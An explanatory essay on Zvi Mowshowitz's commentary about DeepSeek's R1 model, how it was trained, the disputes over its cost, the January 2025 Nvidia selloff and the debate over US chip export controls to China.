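# Zvi Mowshowitz on DeepSeek R1, the January 2025 market fall and US chip export controls

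## What happened in January 2025, and what did Mowshowitz write?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is one of the most widely read on artificial intelligence. He expects AI to become far more capable than people, thinks this could kill everyone, and reads most AI news with that in mind.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called R1. It performed close to the best American model of its type at a small fraction of the price, and anyone could download it. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more than $500 billion of market value in a day. Commentators began to argue over whether American companies had overspent on computing, and whether there was still any point in keeping advanced chips from China. Mowshowitz wrote four long posts about R1 in under two weeks and thought most of the alarm was misplaced.

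### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and runs it. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded, owns the company and was its only funder, according to a Wikipedia entry that Michael Tsai quoted in his blog post *DeepSeek* (2025).

In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model of the kind used in chatbots. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or part of one. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of calculation by routing each token to a few specialised parts of the network and leaving the rest idle. Ben Thompson of Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, judged V3 competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at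 about $5.6 million, which excluded most of what it had spent developing the model.

R1 is V3 with further training. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes the two architectures as identical. The further training turned V3 into a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The obvious comparison was OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024. Epoch AI put R1 on par with o1 on benchmarks. In *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), Mowshowitz also considered his own use and other people's tests, and placed R1 "a notch below" o1.

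R1 was much cheaper than o1. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while R1 cost roughly $0.55 and $2.19, a ratio of about 27. Mowshowitz at first put the ratio at about ten for people who only wanted the final answer, because R1's users also pay for the chain of thought. A reader pointed out that o1's users pay for o1's chain of thought too, even though OpenAI hides it. The cost of a task still depends on the length of each model's chain of thought. Kartik Valmeekam found that R1 did about as well as the preview version of o1 on PlanBench, a test of planning, and was 21 times cheaper.

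DeepSeek also published R1's weights, its trained parameters, under a licence that lets anyone run or alter the model. DeepSeek's own website cut R1 off when users asked about Tiananmen Square or the Dalai Lama, sometimes halfway through an answer, but a copy running on a private machine gave a reasonable account of Tiananmen in 1989. One tester did get plenty of refusals from the smaller versions. Mowshowitz concluded that the model had some bias but that most of the censorship came from a layer on top of it.

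R1 also let users read its chain of thought, which Mowshowitz often found more useful than the answer. He later pointed out that Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had shown its reasoning weeks earlier, but hardly anyone had noticed.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released a paper with the model describing its method, which relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base version, with almost nothing else added, and called the result R1-Zero.

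R1-Zero had two rewards. It earned one for a correct final answer, which a program can check if the questions come from mathematics, coding or logic. It earned the other for the right format, with the thinking set off from the answer by a pair of markers. No one graded the thinking itself. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compared each answer with the rest of its group:

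advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The computer scientist Sasha Rush, whom Mowshowitz quoted, summarized the method as "Guess and Check". DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate approaches, one that scores individual reasoning steps and one that searches through a tree of possible answers, and reported that neither worked. Mowshowitz credited the company for publishing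 these failures.

The simple approach worked very well. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent during training, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek sampled many answers and took the most common one. The chains of thought also grew steadily longer. At one stage the model began to stop and reconsider its first approach, which DeepSeek's researchers called an "aha moment" and presented as a striking discovery. Mowshowitz found it less surprising. He argued that ordinary problem-solving habits are all over the text that the base model learned from, so a model rewarded for right answers will naturally take them up. In his third post on R1, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), he quoted a researcher whose experience gives this some support. The researcher had run the same kind of training on various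 models since 2019, and thought the reinforcement learning had stayed much the same while the base models had got better.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it drifted between languages. To fix this DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples of readable reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added check that the model kept to one language.
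3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, added material on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and retrained the base model on the whole collection.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on prompts of every kind, this time also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

Mowshowitz noticed that the last stage left out honesty, usually the third of that set, and he expected the omission to cause trouble. The paper also contains almost no information about the problems and scoring programs DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning, so other laboratories could copy the method more easily than the exact result.

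Finally, DeepSeek trained six smaller models, built on open models from Alibaba and Meta, on R1's outputs, a technique known as distillation. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest could run on a laptop. About 800,000 examples were enough to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

### The chip controls up to January 2025

DeepSeek did all this under American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. It restricted chipmaking equipment at the same time. The chip rule applied only to chips that crossed two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips, which was set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100, which became the standard chip for training large models, was over both.

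So Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market. For AI work it calculates about as fast as an H100, but its links to neighbouring chips run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, which made it legal to sell. Slower links hamper training because a model as large as V3 needs many chips that keep passing results to one another, and the chips have to wait when the links are slow. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

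Thompson wrote that the H800 has less "memory bandwidth" than the H100. That term normally refers to how fast a chip reads its own memory, which is the same for both. His description of DeepSeek's workaround shows that the links between chips were the problem. The engineers assigned over 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing traffic between chips, and had to program them in a low-level language.

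In October 2023, when the H800 had been on sale for well under a year, the Commerce Department replaced its link speed test with limits on processing power, which brought the H800 under the licence requirement. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has far less processing power than an H100 but has fast memory and fast links, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. In January 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, but not the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

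On 13 January 2025, a week before R1 appeared, the outgoing Biden administration announced its broadest chip export controls yet, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rules extended licensing to most of the world, exempted close allies, and capped how many advanced chips most other countries could buy, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Companies had until May to comply. Thompson, a critic of the controls, called the result a "permission-based structure" for chip sales.

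### From release to selloff

Almost everything that alarmed people on 27 January was already public. V3 and its training cost had been known since Christmas, and Mowshowitz had written about them on 31 December in *DeepSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model*. DeepSeek released its phone app on 11 January and R1 on 20 January. The next day, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. *DeepSeek Unstacked*, a round-up of commentary on Substack, opened by comparing the $500 billion with DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost.

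Specialists reacted at once. Thompson wrote about R1 on Tuesday 21 January, and later admitted that he had covered the technology but completely failed to foresee the wider reaction. The financial journalist Joe Weisenthal asked whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or makers of AI infrastructure. Share prices held for the rest of the week.

Meanwhile the app, which was free and showed R1's reasoning, was spreading well beyond people who follow AI. It entered the top ten of Apple's US App Store with around 300,000 downloads a day worldwide, then reached first place. 404 Media's *DeepSeek Mania Shakes AI Industry to Its Core* reported the app's rise and Nvidia's fall, and quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On Monday 27 January, DeepSeek blamed a "large-scale malicious attack" for its service problems. Nvidia closed that day down 16.91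 percent, according to a figure Mowshowitz reproduced two days later, while Apple rose 3.21 percent. In the last of his four posts, *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* (2025), he put the loss of market value at "$500 billion or more".

### The four posts

- *On DeepSeek's r1*, in the week of 20 January: a reading of DeepSeek's paper and a review of what R1 could do, followed by a warning about publishing the weights of ever more capable models.
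- *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, Monday 27 January: a reply to the selloff, written while the market was still open and Nvidia was down 11 percent, and to the claims about cost that were going around with it.
- *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, 29 January: a second go at the cost figure, with the responses from OpenAI and an argument that AI companies would want more chips after R1 and not fewer.
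- *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*, at the end of that week: on OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, on an essay about export controls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and on the increasingly hostile mood towards China in Washington.

The first post came before the selloff. Mowshowitz mentioned Stargate in it as news from "this week", which places it between 21 January and the weekend. It already contains the advice that became the title of the fourth post: "this is only r1, don't get carried away, and Don't Panic". That line opens his answer to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had written that China had "roughly caught up", and to others who were drawing conclusions for American policy.

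In the same post, written before the market moved, he answered Weisenthal's question about valuations by saying that R1 changed little. He thought the market was still pricing serious AI companies far too low, except for those that planned to compete at the cheap end. He was less dismissive of R1 than "Don't Panic" might suggest. He thought V3 and R1 made America's lead look a good deal smaller, and that most of this change in perception should have come in December, with V3.

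## Why did he think investors and commentators had misread R1?

Mowshowitz disagreed with every step of the argument for selling Nvidia. The argument was roughly that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for under $6 million, so good AI needed far fewer chips than assumed, and the companies buying chips by the hundred thousand would soon want fewer. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the selloff that investors were "radically" questioning their assumptions about the AI business, though it added that predictions of Nvidia's doom might be premature. Mowshowitz thought people had misunderstood the $6 million figure and overrated R1, and he expected cheaper AI to increase chip sales.

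### The $5.6 million

The number comes from a table in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips had spent on the training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
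| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

That comes to about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek used its own machines, so nobody paid this bill. The $2 is a guess at what renting them would have cost.

Some people thought the number was a lie. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Thompson replied that the burden of proof was on the doubters, and gave the figures needed to check. He put the work at about 333 billion calculations per token, or roughly 4.9 × 10²⁴ for all 14.8 trillion tokens. The 2,048 chips can in theory do 3.97 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so at full speed they would need about two weeks. DeepSeek reported eight weeks, so its chips only had to average about a quarter of their theoretical speed, which is normal for a large training run. *LLM Architecture,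 Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to V3 and got about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million.

Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for how much text it used. Outsiders can count a published model's parameters but can't verify the number of tokens, as Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in a footnote to his essay on the affair. Mowshowitz accepted the $5.5 million figure anyway, pending better evidence against it. He didn't accept it out of trust in the company, and he mocked another commentator's claim that DeepSeek would never lie.

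In *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz objected that people were treating the computing cost of one training run as the full cost of creating R1. DeepSeek had excluded its earlier research and experiments from that figure, and Mowshowitz said it also left out the engineers, the data, the cluster and the step from V3 to R1. He was only partly right about the cluster, because the figure was based on a rental price, which already includes a share of what the chips cost to buy. But DeepSeek got much of its efficiency by tuning its hardware and software to each other, and nobody could have rented that cluster for eight weeks.

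The post-training row shows how much the table omits. DeepSeek gave V3 some of its reasoning ability by training it on the outputs of an early R1-type model. The row's 5,000 hours can't include making that model, because the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero alone took about 100,000.

Estimates of what DeepSeek spent as a company are far higher, and all come from outsiders. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer. Only about 10,000 of these were thought to be H100s. OODA Loop, a technology news site, quoted an estimate of about $1.3 billion for the servers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and guessed that a year of operations cost $500 million or more. Mowshowitz settled on "hundreds of millions" a year, which he still found very impressive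 compared with the tens of billions he thought American companies were spending.

### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek's January paper on R1 gave no cost for the extra training. Mowshowitz asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a figure, got a guess of another $2 million to $3 million, and called it reasonable.

Claude's guess was seven to ten times too high. DeepSeek disclosed the real numbers in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer version of the paper, training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same chips, and making the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes DeepSeek's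 earlier tests of the method on a smaller model, which used older A100 chips.

Correcting the mistake helps Mowshowitz's argument. He had claimed that anyone with a strong base model could now turn it into a reasoning model quickly and for very little money. This worried him because it made releasing the base model nearly equivalent to releasing the reasoning version. At $295,000, the step is cheaper than he thought. In his fourth post he also cited a reasoning model that a Berkeley team had made for $450, but this is weaker evidence because the team trained it on the outputs of an existing reasoning model.

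### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that people who thought $5.6 million was tiny for the final run were wrong to compare it with billion-dollar training budgets. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its best public model at the time, nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's".

Costs had also been falling fast for everyone. Amodei guessed that the price of training a model of a given quality was dropping about fourfold a year. He allowed another factor of two because he considered V3 somewhat worse than the leading American models. A model like V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as those models and still be on trend, and he thought V3 was on trend "at best". He repeated the fourfold figure in a later interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He thought the new development was that a Chinese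 company had got there first.

Mowshowitz was "largely inclined to agree" with Amodei. But Amodei runs a competitor and wouldn't give the exact cost of Sonnet, so nobody outside Anthropic can check his main comparison. DeepSeek looks better in a comparison based on public figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had taken around 30 million chip-hours, about ten times as many as V3, and wasn't obviously better. Meta released it only five months before V3, and a fourfold annual decline in costs would explain less than a twofold difference over that time. V3 was therefore well ahead of the trend compared with Meta's model, but about on it compared with Anthropic's. This result probably wouldn't have bothered Mowshowitz, who thought Meta was the one company whose AI staff should definitely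 panic.

### R1 against o1

The evidence on R1's quality was mixed. Mowshowitz ranked R1 just below o1, and results on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, gave that ranking some support. R1 scored 15.8 percent, and o1 scored 20.5 percent on its low-effort setting. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who was generally enthusiastic about DeepSeek, also found o1 clearly better at long back-and-forth work, where R1 tended to treat its own earlier words as the user's.

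R1 did tie with o1 for third place on LM Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. Mowshowitz gave this little weight because the same ranking put several models he considered plainly inferior above R1. Praise from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was harder to dismiss. Chen congratulated DeepSeek on "producing an o1-level reasoning model". Reasonable people could disagree about whether R1 matched o1 or fell slightly short of it. The difference also mattered less than it seemed to, because OpenAI had already demonstrated o1's successor, o3. Thompson called o3 far more powerful and rejected the idea that R1 was in the lead.

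R1's price advantage was real, but its size depends on the task. R1 was 27 times cheaper than o1 per token but only about seven times cheaper per question on ARC ($0.06 against $0.43), presumably because R1 produced many more tokens than o1 did on the low-effort setting. Mowshowitz based his early ratio of ten on an estimate generated by R1 that 60 to 80 percent of its output was reasoning, and he left out o1's hidden reasoning. The calculation was bad, but ten is a reasonable guess for some kinds of work.

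A model's price also doesn't show what it costs to run. Thompson thought OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping large margins, which would make DeepSeek's technical advantage smaller than it appears from the prices.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Within days of the selloff, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, and Howard Lutnick, the nominee for Commerce Secretary, agreed. If they were right, R1's low cost left out some work that OpenAI had paid for.

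Mowshowitz found the complaint funny because the company making it had copyright disputes of its own. He thought DeepSeek had probably broken the terms of service, but he considered this "almost certainly not a 'theft' in the sense that is being implied". In his account, R1 was a "fast follow". OpenAI had shown that a reasoning model was possible, and DeepSeek had worked out how to build one, which is much easier than going first.

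The way DeepSeek trained R1 gives this some support. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek couldn't buy access and copy the reasoning, and R1-Zero learned from automatic scoring of its own attempts. But DeepSeek could still have used other companies' models to train V3 or to produce the examples it used to fine-tune R1. Thompson thought DeepSeek had probably used answers from GPT-4o or Claude to give V3 better training text. He had no proof, but he believed the practice was so common that "it would be odd if they didn't". He also suspected that some gaps in R1's abilities pointed to distillation from o1 Pro, OpenAI's most expensive version of o1.

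Mowshowitz wrote that V3 was "definitely not distillation at all". His reason was that DeepSeek had told everyone how it trained both models. He could not have known this for certain, and a few days earlier he had laughed at the idea of taking an AI company's word for such things.

The evidence about what came later is better. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The accusation concerns a different company's model and later conduct, so it doesn't settle how DeepSeek made V3 or R1, but it does make Thompson's general assumption about the industry look sound.

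### Would cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the selloff by citing the "Jevons paradox", a phrase many people then repeated. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose each AI task needs a tenth of the computing it did before, and its price falls by the same proportion. Total computing then rises by 60 percent if people run 16 times as many tasks, but falls by 40 percent if they run only six times as many. So efficiency alone doesn't show whether chip sales will rise or fall, and both sides needed a view about how much more AI people would want.

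Mowshowitz thought companies would want a great deal more chips. If he were running Meta or Google, he wrote, he would want as many as he could get, "even more than before", both to serve all the new users and to do the research needed to reach the next model first. Reasoning models also add to the demand for chips, since they do better when they write more before answering. He also thought Nvidia could have sold every chip it made with or without this extra demand, given how it set its prices.

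He acknowledged that he would be wrong if AI were close to the limit of how good it could get and people had a fixed set of uses for it, because efficiency would then just make those uses cheaper. He thought anyone who held this view must not believe in AGI, and had probably not noticed what existing models could already do.

Others who knew the industry mostly agreed with him. Amodei said AI companies put every efficiency gain into training smarter models, and called Nvidia's fall "baffling". Lee pointed out that computing had been getting cheaper for 60 years while chipmakers grew. Morgan Stanley asked around and found nobody was changing their plans to buy chips. SemiAnalysis thought people invoked Jevons too often, but that he was closer to the truth than the pessimists. It reported that new demand was already affecting H100 prices.

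### The better case against Nvidia

Nvidia's shareholders depend on total demand for chips, but they also need customers to keep buying from Nvidia at prices that leave it very large profits. The more serious bears concentrated on this second need.

Just before the selloff, Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, published a long argument that Nvidia's defences against competitors were weaker than investors believed. The financial columnist Matt Levine suggested that it might have helped cause the fall. Mowshowitz called Emanuel's case about competition a good argument, and agreed that R1's design might make that competition stiffer. He rejected Emanuel's further conclusion that the whole industry had bought far too much computing power. He also couldn't understand why Emanuel hadn't bet against the stock.

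Thompson explained the competitive threat to Nvidia in more detail. Nvidia has two main advantages: programmers write AI software in CUDA, which runs only on its chips, and it is much better than anyone else at joining many chips into what is effectively one machine. American companies had found it easiest to keep paying for both. DeepSeek had shown that good engineers could do remarkable things with weaker hardware, partly by bypassing CUDA in places. Thompson thought some customers might now run finished models on single chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, since the quality of the links between chips hardly matters for that use. He also expected more interest in specialised chips. He still saw three things in Nvidia's favour: DeepSeek's methods would work even better on better chips, lower prices would increase use, and reasoning models need a lot of computing. But he concluded that the stock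 faced uncertainty that investors hadn't priced in.

Mowshowitz's reply to Thompson doesn't really answer this. Thompson had said that his positive picture was "of the long run" while "today is the short run", and Mowshowitz objected that share prices are supposed to reflect the long run already. That is a fair point about markets, but Thompson was talking about the big technology companies that buy computing, and he was gloomier about Nvidia. The Jevons paradox doesn't help much here either, because people could use far more AI and run a growing share of it on other companies' chips.

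### Why the price fell when it did

If DeepSeek caused the fall, it was odd that investors took a week to react to R1 and a month to react to V3. Mowshowitz put this down to mood. He thought people had bought Nvidia partly for its earnings and prospects, and partly because the price kept rising and they feared missing out. The app's sudden fame damaged that mood. Some holders had also bought with borrowed money, and a sharp fall forced them to sell, pushing the price down further. He noted that Bitcoin had dropped 5.4 percent, though nothing about DeepSeek should hurt a cryptocurrency. He did think stronger Chinese competition justified some decline in American technology shares.

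He said he was writing quickly. He also disclosed that he owned Nvidia stock and had bought more that day, so he stood to profit if he was right.

Lee proposed a different cause. Late on Monday President Trump announced plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's. Lee suspected that someone had tipped off traders beforehand, which would explain the timing of the fall and why Nvidia's share price didn't fall again after the announcement. He admitted that he couldn't prove it.

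In *Lemon, It's Wednesday* Mowshowitz replied that Trump had talked about such tariffs before and was probably bluffing, so the news didn't justify Nvidia's 17 percent fall. Other price moves that day also fit the tariff theory badly. TSMC fell 12 percent, less than Nvidia, though the tariffs were aimed at its products. Apple, which also depends on TSMC for its chips, rose. Some American electricity companies fell by 20 percent or more, which expectations of fewer data centres would explain far better than worries about Taiwan.

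An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon offered a more reasonable motive for selling. He suggested that DeepSeek's success might lead the US government to restrict Nvidia's foreign sales further. Later that week Nvidia fell about 5 percent, reportedly on news that the administration was considering limits on the H20. An investor could have anticipated such limits on Monday without misunderstanding R1.

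On Tuesday Nvidia rose 8.8 percent. Mowshowitz wrote that it had regained half its losses, but it had regained 43 percent, because the percentage gain was on a lower price. A share that began at $100 would have fallen to about $83 and recovered to about $90. One day's gain is also poor evidence that the fall was a mistake, since volatile shares often rebound.

Nvidia's later sales are better evidence. Its revenue was $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the selloff, and rose 65 percent to $215.9 billion the following year. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were planning to spend roughly $650 billion that year, much of it on data centres for AI. Investors who sold because they thought R1 meant the industry would need fewer chips were wrong about the following year. It is harder to say how much of the growth came from AI getting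 cheaper, as Mowshowitz's argument requires, and how much came from AI getting better.

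## Did R1 show that the export controls had failed?

Keeping chips from China only makes sense if computing power matters. Some people took R1 as proof that it mattered less than everyone had thought, and concluded that the controls had failed or even backfired. Ben Thompson disliked the controls, but he took a more careful position.

### What Thompson wrote in January

Thompson's Stratechery piece, published on the day of the selloff, starts with the argument for keeping the ban. He wrote that America's lead in software was disappearing and that know-how can't be embargoed. But chips are physical objects, and he thought the US was "justified in keeping them away from China". He also accepted that DeepSeek would do even better with more computing power.

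Then he asked for "some humility". He wrote that earlier versions of the ban "seem to have directly led to DeepSeek's innovations", citing the design of V3. DeepSeek's engineers had done a huge amount of work to get around the H800's slow links, which only made sense for a company stuck with that chip. With H100s, they would probably have built a bigger cluster and skipped most of that work. He added that their methods would also help people using smuggled Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend, the main Chinese alternative. The thinking behind the ban bothered him most. He argued that denying China existing technology might work for a while, but in the long run it would create Chinese competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, which the US dominates.

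He never said outright that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) came closer two days later, arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. On this view, engineers who can't get more chips have to use the ones they have efficiently, so once China makes its own advanced chips it will have good hardware and better algorithms. Brookings also complained that Chinese companies could buy banned chips on the black market or rent computing power abroad. This fits badly with its main argument, because a company that can easily smuggle or rent chips has much less need to use them efficiently.

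How much did DeepSeek really owe to scarcity? RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that American companies have limited budgets too, and also release smaller and more efficient models. If having fewer chips led to better research, small start-ups would be leading the field. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, added that a company may need a lot of chips to learn how to use fewer, since it has to find efficient methods by trial and error. DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s from before the controls. (Lennart Heim is also one of the two authors of the RAND piece, so these are not independent opinions.)

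Thompson's narrower claim about the H800 holds up better. DeepSeek's workaround for slow links is hard to explain without the controls. But the workaround is also the part least likely to help Huawei, because DeepSeek wrote it in a low-level language for Nvidia chips. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V3's predecessor, V2, would carry over more easily. It compresses the data a model keeps in memory while it works. Saving memory is useful on any chip, so scarcity is a weaker explanation for this technique.

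### The proposal to end the ban

A month later, Thompson went much further in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting TSMC make chips designed by Chinese companies, including Huawei.

Thompson's main reason was the risk of war over Taiwan. A war would probably destroy TSMC's factories, so China has a strong reason not to attack as long as it needs TSMC's chips. Under the controls, China was learning to manage without those chips, while American AI had come to depend completely on TSMC. Thompson wanted to make China dependent on TSMC again. He also thought that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's best chips would have less reason to help Huawei build an alternative to CUDA. And if the US did manage to keep China from developing AI that mattered militarily, China might attack sooner.

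He combined this with a stricter ban on chipmaking equipment to hold back SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, and make China depend more on TSMC. He admitted that this could create the same kind of Chinese competitors he had warned about in January. He also admitted that his plan "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI", and that some of its parts, taken alone, seemed dangerous to him. Soon afterwards he wrote, in a summary in Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, that "ending the chip ban might be a mistake", and hoped that people who wanted tighter limits would see that they could be wrong too.

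Thompson's February argument mostly doesn't depend on the controls having failed. He assumed that they were holding Chinese AI back to some extent, but thought this didn't justify the risk to Taiwan. He cited R1 mainly as a reason to doubt that the US could cut China off completely.

### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz answered the February proposal in one sentence of his weekly post *AI 106 Not So Fast*, in a passage about which chatbots he was using. He strongly disagreed with most of Thompson's piece and said that letting Huawei use TSMC "seems completely insane to me". He didn't discuss the Taiwan argument there, although it was the main one.

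Mowshowitz hadn't argued with Thompson about the chip ban in January either. In his passage on Thompson in *Lemon, It's Wednesday*, he praised Thompson's technical explanations and disputed his views on open models, regulation and the market, but didn't mention the ban. He was defending the controls that week against other people, who wanted to drop them.

He pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had named chips as the constraint. As Heim and Huang quote him, Liang said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He said this before R1 drew Washington's attention to him, so it is hard to dismiss as lobbying. Mowshowitz also noted that once DeepSeek was famous, it asked for support for computing infrastructure in China.

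Heim and Huang also cite Liang as admitting to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but the quotation they give doesn't quite support this, because he was describing how much computing power DeepSeek needed rather than how much it had. Liang said DeepSeek needed twice as much to get the same results, and twice as much again because it used data less efficiently. V3's efficiency probably closed much of that gap.

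Mowshowitz also argued that DeepSeek's methods would produce better models with more computing power, and that American companies could read its papers and apply the same ideas to far more chips. Thompson agreed with him on this. According to Heim and Huang, greater efficiency lets companies with few chips match existing models and lets companies with many chips build better ones. Controls can therefore help the US stay ahead, but if the worry is that China will reach a particular dangerous capability, more efficient methods mean that controls can only delay it.

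Mowshowitz also thought China was already building its own chips as fast as it could, and wouldn't slow down if the US relaxed the controls. And he thought every chip sold to China was one that an American company didn't get. This holds only while Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, which was probably the case in 2025.

Some people wanted to relax the controls partially. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who acknowledged a conflict of interest, suggested allowing sales of chips for running finished models. Mowshowitz replied that much of those chips' computing power could be used for training too. This is especially true of the trial-and-error training that produced R1. For the same reason, RAND wanted to stop sales of the H20.

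### Which rule did R1 test?

DeepSeek's legal H800s performed much like H100s for its purposes. Heim and Huang therefore date the real restrictions on AI chips to October 2023, when the US closed this loophole. According to RAND, the Commerce Department noticed its mistake within a month of issuing the first rules, then took most of a year to fix it. If it had acted faster, DeepSeek might have had to train on H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

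R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but almost no evidence about the 2023 rule. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to Congress about DeepSeek, saw "some merit" in parts of the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the claim that advanced chips were no longer needed in huge numbers. Mowshowitz quoted Dean Ball, a policy writer and self-described sceptic of the controls, as saying that R1 was no sign they were failing.

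Supporters expected the 2023 rule to matter more with time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* explained that the performance limit stays fixed while chips improve, so the rule bars a growing share of the market. Meanwhile, China's stockpiled chips become outdated. This argument is reasonable, but it can excuse any failure to date, so supporters need to say when the controls should start to constrain China. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz predicted that this would happen in 2025 and 2026.

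### Huawei's chips

Huawei is the obvious candidate for Thompson's long-run competitor. Chris McGuire, a technology policy official under Biden, reviewed the production figures in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in autumn 2025. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while a press report implied about 300,000, with 600,000 planned for 2026. Nvidia was making about 5 million, and McGuire thought each was five or six times better than a Huawei chip. Multiplying these figures gives Nvidia roughly 80 to 150 times Huawei's output of computing power.

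That ratio overstates the gap between American and Chinese AI companies, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, whether bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. Other analysts thought Huawei could make millions of chips a year. But even if the ratio were off several-fold, Huawei would still be far behind. It didn't expect to beat its current best chip until the end of 2027, and McGuire thought the new chip would only match the H100, which dates from 2022. He calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to equal Nvidia's output.

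Thompson had suggested in February that Huawei could still do well at running trained models, because that depends more on memory speed than on computing power. McGuire expected Nvidia to be at least four times ahead on memory speed too.

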